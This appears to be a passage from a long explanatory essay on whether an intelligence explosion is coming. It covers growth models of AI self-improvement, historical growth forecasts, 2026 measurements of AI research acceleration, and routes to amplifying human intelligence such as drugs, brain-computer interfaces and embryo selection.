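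With $C$ fixed, growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows if it is smaller. Hanson's engineer works alone, so no effort is wasted on coordination and growth accelerates for any $\beta$ below 1. With a crowd of researchers whose $\lambda$ is 0.5, growth accelerates only if $\beta$ is below 0.5. Copying can therefore supply the labour for an explosion without causing one, if the copies get in each other's way.

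Ord notes that, strictly speaking, this is a model of a labour explosion, since $A$ measures how efficiently an AI researcher runs and the researcher's intelligence never changes. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Economists usually report the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, which they call the returns to research effort, or $r$. Progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and fades when it is below. Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$, based on past data from three areas of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, $r$ stayed at that level and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

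These estimates of $r$ are high enough for an explosion, but not by a safe margin. AI companies were also buying far more computing power each year during the period studied, which makes it difficult to separate its contribution to progress from that of the researchers. If computing power contributed more than the estimates assume, the true $r$ is lower. The estimates also describe research that people directed, and $r$ could fall once the easier improvements are gone. Chan and colleagues, citing work by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

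### Computers for experiments and time for each cycle

More's point about waiting for experiments appears in these models as a shortage of computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers gain little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as showing that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, the shortage matters much less. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but nobody knows whether this works for the most important discoveries.

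Tasks that AI cannot do impose a similar limit. If people must still do a twentieth of the work at their old speed, research can become at most twenty times faster, however many machines do the rest. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, but research could not keep getting faster unless engineers kept automating the remaining work.

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but Ord points out that an AI system has to finish designing, training and testing its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that progress can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. When the task stays equally hard, Hanson's engineer would have to complete the thousandth improvement in about half a minute and the two-thousandth in about a thousandth of a second. A large training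 run can now take three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by making training more efficient or by improving a finished model without retraining it, but presumably not below some minimum length.

A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but growth can still be fast. Ord considers an extreme case in which each cycle adds the square of the capability already reached. A system that starts at 10 would reach 110 after one cycle, 12,210 after two and about 149 million after three. If each cycle took three months, this would take nine months.

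## What the records of growth show

Models of self-improvement produce either explosive growth or gains that die out, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well. Another approach is to check whether growth sped up in the past and whether it is speeding up now. Population has one of the longest records, which led to an unusually precise forecast.

### The population forecast of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois predicted in the journal *Science* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

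$$N(t) = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $t$ is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the plain hyperbola $1/(t_0 - t)$. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, and they gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete for food, but people can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore control nature better and grow even faster. The paper assumed that technology would keep everyone fed and expected the problem to be overcrowding.

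That Friday has now passed. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Umpleby, who kept a list of the replies and later checks, published his own check in 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. Within a few years, the curve had risen above the actual population.

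The formula's growth rate had diverged from the actual rate much earlier. The formula requires population to grow by $0.99/(2026.87 - t)$ a year, which is 1.5% in 1960 and 15.5% by 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell to about 1%. Most of the fall came from women having fewer children. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the average number of live births per woman as 4.97 in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted society to control births so that the average family had just over two children, and the average came close to that mostly without such control.

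The formula depended on the assumption that more people would produce better technology, which would in turn lead to still more people. The second part of this assumption stopped holding once richer parents chose to have fewer children. The two thousand years of data that the formula fit well showed no sign of this change, because for nearly all of that time extra output had gone into feeding extra people.

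### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output might have kept accelerating even though population did not. In June 1998, three months before the extropians debated Vinge's singularity, Hanson (1998) told their mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that economic history looked like a sequence of separate exponential growth modes. The world economy was then doubling every 15 years, and he thought it might switch within about 50 years to a mode with a doubling time between one month and four years.

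Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, developed the idea with a series for world product covering two million years. He took the series from the economist Brad De Long and updated the prehistoric population figures. Three modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fitted it well. Each increased world product by a factor of a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. A factor of 256 is eight doublings, which would take 120 years at the pace he gave in 1998, so the industrial mode, which had already lasted about a century, might be nearing its end. A mode a hundred times faster than industry would double the economy in about 55 days.

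Hanson said the record suggested this only "weakly", and even that may be too strong. Three modes give just two transitions from which to forecast a third. His estimate of the next doubling time also fell from months or years to days between 1998 and 2000. Roodman points out that the underlying model strangely has every mode, including industry, already growing among our ape-like ancestors but taking a very long time to become large enough to notice.

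The next growth mode has not yet appeared, though the 50 years Hanson allowed for it run until 2048. By Roodman's figures, world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is slower than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from.

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the same history could also reflect continuous acceleration. The two readings differ in how much warning people would get. If growth modes replace one another, the growth rate can look steady until shortly before a jump, but under continuous acceleration it should already be rising.

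### Roodman's explosion

Roodman tested the continuous version. Writing $Y$ for gross world product, he modelled its growth rate informally as

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{random shocks}.$$

Here $s$ reflects investment, $\delta$ is usually a small loss from depreciation, and $B$ measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential on average. If $B$ is positive, growth is roughly hyperbolic and the formula can go to infinity, which Roodman calls an explosion. The shocks represent luck, such as a plague that delays an invention by centuries.

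His preferred estimate, from data going back to 10,000 BCE, puts $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then multiplies the investment-driven part of its growth rate by almost 1.5. Starting from the economy of 2019, the model makes an explosion practically certain, with an even chance that it comes by 2047. The date moves a good deal with the data:

| Data | Median year of explosion |
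|---|---|
| World product from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, stopping in 2000, with De Long's figures | 2022 |
| World product from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World product from 1 million BCE, one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

One of these dates, 2022, has already passed. Since it was a median, that alone doesn't refute the model. But adding 19 years of actual growth to the preferred series pushed its date back by 16 years. The predicted explosion is still almost as far off as it was before, which is a bad sign for the model.

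Roodman found the same weakness in his own model. If the model were right, world product would land above its median prediction about as often as below it. But since 1960 each observation has fallen lower in its predicted range than the one before, because growth has not accelerated as much as the model predicted. The model fit income per person even worse, with the typical simulated history exploding before 6600 BCE.

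The data are also less independent of von Foerster's than they look. For most of history nobody recorded output, and growth in world product was mostly growth in population. A curve fitted to world product therefore reflects much of the population pattern that broke down in the 1960s.

Roodman treats the model's infinite output as a sign that the model has left out something that will soon matter, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes only that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest. In a plain-language account for his employer, Open Philanthropy, he adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that nobody can be sure the current one is different.

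A colleague replied in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that steady growth since 1880 is what one would expect if new ideas keep getting harder to find. The number of people looking for ideas then has to grow exponentially just to keep technology growing at a constant rate. Growth accelerates only when more output produces more people, which it no longer does.

This reply explains why the old acceleration ended, but it also shows how it could return. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers very effectively. Output could then buy more machine workers and researchers, regardless of how many children people had. The historical record suggests that a similar loop once worked with people in place of machines, but it cannot show whether such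 machines are possible.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of that substitution in American statistics. He set out the model and results described here in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) and published the final article in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (2021).

Cheap computing does not by itself make the whole economy grow quickly, because people also need things that software cannot provide, such as food. In his model, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can use information technology in place of labour and other inputs. If it is below one, the scarce inputs limit growth, and further progress in computing eventually stops raising it. If it stays above one, production shifts towards the input that is improving fastest, and growth accelerates without limit.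 In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose rapidly, even as labour's share of income fell towards zero.

Nordhaus then listed signs that should appear as such a singularity approached, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year:

| Sign | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
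| Capital and labour substitute easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | none |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | Negative | none |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Positive | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | none |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive | more than a century away |
| Productivity is surging in other industries, hidden by poor measurement of technology | Negative | none |

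The negative result on productivity is the most telling. Growth in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, peaked in the 1950s and averaged only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Later figures have not changed this result much. According to FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, between 2001 and 2023 real American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the early housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. It adds that Kurzweil, who had expected technology to lift growth, acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

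These tests are good at detecting a singularity already under way in the economy but much worse at predicting one. The elasticity describes the machines businesses had when statisticians collected the data, and a machine that could do most people's jobs would change it. Projecting capital's share forward at half a point a year assumes that no such machine arrives. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Are we approaching the singularity?* about whether Nordhaus's detailed tests should outweigh Roodman's simple curve. Nordhaus has the better evidence on what has happened so far, and it shows no break.

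### How fast AI is improving

AI research is a small part of the economy, so it could speed up for some time before the change showed up in national accounts. People who measure it directly need to distinguish three claims. The first is that growth is fast but steady, with a short, constant doubling time. The second is that growth is getting faster, perhaps only because a company has found a better method or spent more money. The third is that growth sustains itself, meaning that improvements in AI would keep progress accelerating even if the supply of chips, money and human researchers stopped growing.

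The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Earlier in 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that recent models can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

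If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. Two more years at that rate would take it from 40 hours to 4,000, roughly two years of a person's work. But a constant doubling time, however short, is steady exponential growth. METR's earlier estimate was about four months, and because the two estimates used different sets of tasks, the change to 3.6 is too small to count as an acceleration.

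Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for self-improvement, which requires judgement about which experiments are worth running.

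In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the horizon exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He compares forecasts based on it with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He reports that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This is a good argument against treating a test score as a measure of what a company can hand over to a machine. But his comparison covers only a few months, and it is weaker evidence about whether the systems are improving faster than they used to.

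The research group Epoch AI has a measure that goes back further, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best publicly known score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Among released models alone, progress over those two years looks fast but fairly steady.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

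The results differ when unreleased models are included. From August to October 2026, METR's staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed its researchers. Infobae's Spanish-language article *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

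That interval excludes steady growth at the old rate, so the evidence for faster growth at this one company is fairly strong. But the evidence depends on the index. Nobody knows whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down, and METR warned that tests with checkable answers may overstate the improvement. METR also thought the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

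METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with great uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as confident that the cause was not "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". This rules out faster growth in computing power, but computing power could still have been growing the whole time.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for individual employees is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

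### The argument over a factor of two

In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

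Anthropic's public statement and METR's twofold estimate are easier to reconcile than they look because they measure different things. METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, total progress would have to run at about 2.7 times its old pace for AI's multiplier to reach 2. METR's range extends to 3, so its estimate doesn't rule out a doubling from AI alone.

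The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a sufficiently large acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the company appeared to have crossed it, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The same post says the results surprised METR's team, which had not expected much acceleration.

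Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis. His reason is plausible, but for now the public has METR's judgement and little of the evidence behind it.

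None of these findings shows growth that sustains itself. Researchers at Anthropic still mainly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' September conclusion about the threshold for an explosion. After only one year at a doubled pace, a lasting step up to a higher speed would also look much the same as the start of a runaway, as it did in the first doubling of Hanson's engineer.

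To tell them apart, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising while spending on chips and staff stayed level, or find a way to separate those contributions in the data. METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, computing power and data that might stop progress over the next twelve months, and saw no evidence of a major one. It said it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

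## Should human minds be raised, or machine minds built?

Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence, whether with tools and computer interfaces or with drugs and biology, instead of building a mind greater than any human's. The extropians mostly wanted to enhance themselves. Yudkowsky at first thought AI was the quicker route to a singularity, but later decided that enhancing humans was the safer one. Amplification is an older idea than either movement, and its early advocates disagreed about how much of the thinking to leave to the person.

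### Amplifiers and partners

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, saw little point in looking for cleverer people. Tests had found few with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. The Romans could have bred stronger slaves, he wrote, but heavy work changed only when Watt found a way to use the power latent in nature. A workman's muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower, while his machines may supply a thousand, or 10,000 times as much. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million, though only as a figure of speech, since IQ can't be multiplied this way.

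Ashby thought of intelligence as selection. He thought the hard part was rejecting unwanted ideas, since producing ideas is easy. Even the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. People can amplify selection by doing it in two stages. For example, a man who needs a plumber chooses between Brown and Green, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000, a choice of $\log_2 50{,}000 = 15.6$ bits. Ashby imagined a machine doing the same for a whole society. People would ask for, say, fewer than 100,000 unemployed and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would reject one arrangement after another until it found a stable one that met the conditions.

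The person contributes very little to this arrangement, and most people would now call such a machine an AI. It would also amplify a careless request as readily as a good one. A request that every family have £500, for example, could be met by inflation alone. The machine also needs a better method than chance, because Ashby's equation is one of about $2^{73}$ strings of the same length, and a computer checking a billion a second would take 300,000 years to try them all.

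The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted people to stay involved. In 1957 he recorded the hours he regarded as work and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to preparing to think. For example, he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Computers could do the searching, calculating and plotting while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. If computers had eliminated the 85%, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. Any further gain would have required machines to help with the remaining 15%.

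Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and proposed symbiosis for the "fairly long interim" before that. An Air Force study's guess was that machines would be doing much militarily useful thinking on their own by 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the period might be 10 years or 500.

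Douglas Engelbart, whose team Hanson later used as an example against Yudkowsky, doubted that intelligence was what limited people. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he treated a thinker as a trained person together with his tools, language and methods, and believed that improving any of these would lead to improvements in the others. To see how much a tool matters, his group tied a pencil to a brick. People wrote with it more slowly and less precisely, and had to use bigger letters if they hurried. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and made fewer long calculations, and would probably have developed different ideas.

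Engelbart recommended pursuing the quickest gains first, beginning with tools for computer programmers, and using the extra effectiveness to pursue the next ones. Singularitarians expect the same feedback from a machine that improves itself. Engelbart's feedback loop, though, includes a person, who has to learn each new tool before it can help with the next.

### Vinge's case for amplification

Vinge included computer interfaces and biology among his four routes to a superhuman mind, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building pure AI. He argued that the hardest problems are already solved in humans, so building on them ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then creating one in a machine. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small step toward amplified intelligence. He thought that in 1993 someone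 with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

He proposed projects that computer scientists could start at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a program. Displays could let people use their intuition to guide a computer's search through a difficult problem. Decision-support systems, which he found too much like oracles, could take guidance from their users as well as give it. Groups working over a network could develop their own rules of order and act almost as one organism. He also wanted portable access to computers and networks, which mobile phones have since provided. Of all these projects, he thought the internet was progressing fastest.

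Vinge's ideas for direct links to the brain were more speculative. He thought even a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might learn to use a computer link if it was present while they formed.

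The argument that starting with humans gives a head start works well for tools, which leave the brain as it is, but less well for changing the brain. Because the brain evolved, it has no documentation, and a failed surgical experiment injures a patient. AI researchers don't fully understand their neural networks either, but they can copy one, alter it and delete the result in one afternoon.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer, but he was disappointed. Enhancing individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite", because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly. A creature designed from scratch might be kinder. In his 2005 talk, Vinge credited his friend Mike Gannis with a sharper version of this worry, which was that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, Gannis would trust only himself to go first.

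Vinge suggested two remedies. Since nobody could ban secret military work on amplification, governments should encourage public research, and as many people as possible should share in the benefits. Both would make it harder for a small group to dominate everyone else, although neither would make anyone less aggressive. He still saw one clear advantage in amplification, which was that it might help researchers keep up with the transition and retain some control over it if it took years.

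### Enhancing the people who already exist

Extropians had a case for amplifying human intelligence even if building machine minds was easier, because owning a brilliant machine does not make a person any smarter. An adult who takes a drug or uses an implant can also consent to it, judge its effects, and often stop.

David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, describes a biological version of the intelligence explosion. He expects "biohackers" to edit their own genes, first one at a time and then in clusters of hundreds, with the help of narrow AI that finds errors in the human genome. They would then use their improved minds to make further edits. He wants this process to bring happiness as well as intelligence, and to end suffering throughout the living world.

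Genetics fits More's philosophy less well than Pearce's, because the methods closest to use act before birth, when parents choose for the child. Strictly speaking, selecting among embryos doesn't enhance anyone, since it only determines which of several possible children is born. Even setting aside the charge of eugenics, an extropian who cares most about self-direction should therefore prefer drugs, interfaces or gene therapy for adults.

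### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the extropians' list that he expected the singularity to come through AI. He called human enhancement a "Slow Horizon". It is a two-stage cycle in which minds develop a technology that must then produce better minds, whereas an AI can work directly on itself. He had written guides to raising intelligence by brain surgery, but the methods took years and had to begin in infancy to be really effective. He thought that, at most, a few people enhanced this way might write the AI's last lines of code. A day earlier, Yudkowsky had admitted to Hanson that his description of a self-improving AI would be irrelevant if the singularity came through neurological enhancement.

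He later set a 2010 deadline for superintelligence, which strengthened the argument because a baby enhanced in 2000 would have been only ten by then.

Yudkowsky later became less certain. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009) reproduces a passage from his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In it, he considers someone who is nervous about AI and would rather scan humans into computers first, then upgrade them slowly. He argues that a faithful copy has to include every biological accident that affects how the brain processes information, so it needs far more computing power than the brain has. By the time anyone could upload a person, other people would probably have more than enough hardware for an AI, and might finish one first. He nevertheless says he is not strongly confident that friendly AI is easier or safer than enhancement, and writes that he "may switch jobs"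 if someone finds a method that is safer, easier and powerful enough to matter.

*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, covers a similar argument. If uploads came before AI, many fast minds would already exist when AI arrived, so its arrival should be less explosive, and controllers closer to the AI's level might find it easier to control. But humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, and the group's summary leaves it unclear whether the total risk would fall.

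Yudkowsky now favours enhancement, though of a more modest kind. He and Nate Soares explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers cannot solve the alignment problem, which is to build an AI that reliably wants what its makers intend, and cannot even tell when they have failed. They compare them to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. Such people, they add, would also come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

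This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2001 sponge argument that a kind person should stay kind if greater intelligence doesn't change their goals. That condition is more plausible for a small enhancement than a large one, so Yudkowsky and Soares want slow, limited enhancement of visibly altruistic people inside a well-designed institution. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

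Yudkowsky and Vinge draw opposite conclusions from human nature. When Vinge suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder, he assumed that its designers could choose its character. Current methods of building AI support Yudkowsky on this point, because engineers cannot simply inspect a trained system to learn its goals.

Cleverer people could also help in ways other than solving alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such people could negotiate better treaties. They might also advance medicine and science so quickly that nobody would need to risk superhuman AI to get its benefits.

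tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a shorter argument, using "HIA" for human intelligence amplification. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction. The present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. Therefore raising it would probably reduce the risk. The weak premise is the first. A species slightly less clever than ours might never have invented nuclear weapons or AI, and could have been safer for it. One can answer that those inventions already exist and people now need the intelligence to manage them, but enhanced people might also use theirs to build a dangerous AI sooner.

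### Drugs

All these arguments assume that people can be made much more intelligent, but the available drugs do little for healthy adults. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials that gave healthy adults single doses. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved scores on cognitive tests by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. These gains would equal about three and two points on the IQ scale, but the trials measured skills such as memory and attention, and only while the drug was active.

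Two experiments suggest that the drugs mostly change how much effort people make. Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on different days, and the players played more than 3,000 fifteen-minute games against a computer. On each of the three drugs, they thought longer, lost more games on time and scored no better overall. Modafinil and methylphenidate improved scores only when the researchers excluded games lost on time or adjusted for thinking time. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack. On stimulants, people worked harder and made more moves, but their moves were worse and they were no more likely to find the best set.

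### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces have made more progress, but only as a treatment for paralysis. Francis Willett's group at Stanford University placed electrodes in the brains of people who could no longer write or speak clearly, and trained software to decode what they were trying to write or say. Nicholas Card's group at the University of California, Davis decoded attempted speech with far fewer errors. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, gave its first patient control of a computer cursor in 2024.

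| Interface | Year | People in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, attempted handwriting | 2021 | 1 | 90 characters a minute |
| Stanford, attempted speech | 2023 | 1 | 62 words a minute, 24% of them wrong |
| Davis, attempted speech | 2024 | 1 | about 32 words a minute, 2.5% of them wrong |
| Neuralink, cursor | 2024 | 1 | 8 bits per second |

English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 62 words a minute is about six bits per second. That is far below the 100 bits per second Vinge mentioned, but it means a great deal to someone who can no longer speak. By September 2025, Neuralink had implanted devices in twelve people.

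None of these devices lets a patient do more than a healthy person can. People talk at about 160 words a minute, or some 16 bits per second, and Neuralink's staff scored about 10 bits per second on the cursor task with an ordinary mouse. The biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that human behaviour of every kind, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, runs at around 10 bits per second. If they are right, the main obstacle is how fast the brain decides what to send, not the electrodes, and a merger of the sort Kurzweil describes would need a device that does some of the thinking.

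### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and clinics can read the DNA of each. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. If the parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over an average embryo is

$$\text{gain} = c_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}.$$

Here $c_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula halves it because siblings' scores vary only half as much as those of unrelated people. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is

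$$\frac{1.54 \times 15 \times 0.316}{1.41} \approx 5 \text{ points}.$$

More embryos help surprisingly little:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

Published estimates differ mainly in the assumed accuracy of the score. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. That figure matches the last column, so it requires a score far more accurate than any that existed then. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that selection using the scores then available would gain about 2.5 points. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect, was telling prospective clients they could gain more than six points by choosing among ten embryos. Under the formula, that gain would require a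 score that explains about 14% of the variation.

These are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues tested the method on height, for which scores are much more accurate, in 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families. An embryo may also fail to implant, in which case the parents have to use the next best.

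The score usually predicts less within a family than across the population, because it partly reflects the home that parents with certain genes provide, and all the embryos would grow up in the same home. In 2019, Saskia Selzam and colleagues compared twins and found that scores predicted intelligence and school results about 60% more strongly between families than within them. If the effect among siblings is, say, 70% of the effect in the general population, the five points shrink to 3.6.

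Most of the people in the studies behind these scores have European ancestry, and the scores are less accurate for everyone else. Alicia Martin and colleagues found in 2019 that accuracy across 17 traits was 78% lower for people of African ancestry. If the same holds for IQ, a score that explains 10% of the variation in Europeans would explain about 2% in Africans, and the gain from choosing among ten embryos would be about 2.4 points.

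Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection. If laboratories could grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, they could breed several generations in a dish within a few years and add up the gains. Nobody has yet produced a child from human eggs or sperm made this way. Even if the technique worked, laboratories would be using the score to predict the effects of gene combinations that no person has ever had.

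### People working with AI

The tools that Licklider and Engelbart wanted have improved far more than brains have. One of Vinge's projects, chess played by humans with computers, shows what can happen next. In June 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had won 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to any combination of humans and programs, beating grandmasters who also had strong machines. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner has little to add. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly every game is now a draw.

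*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have assumed the opposite.

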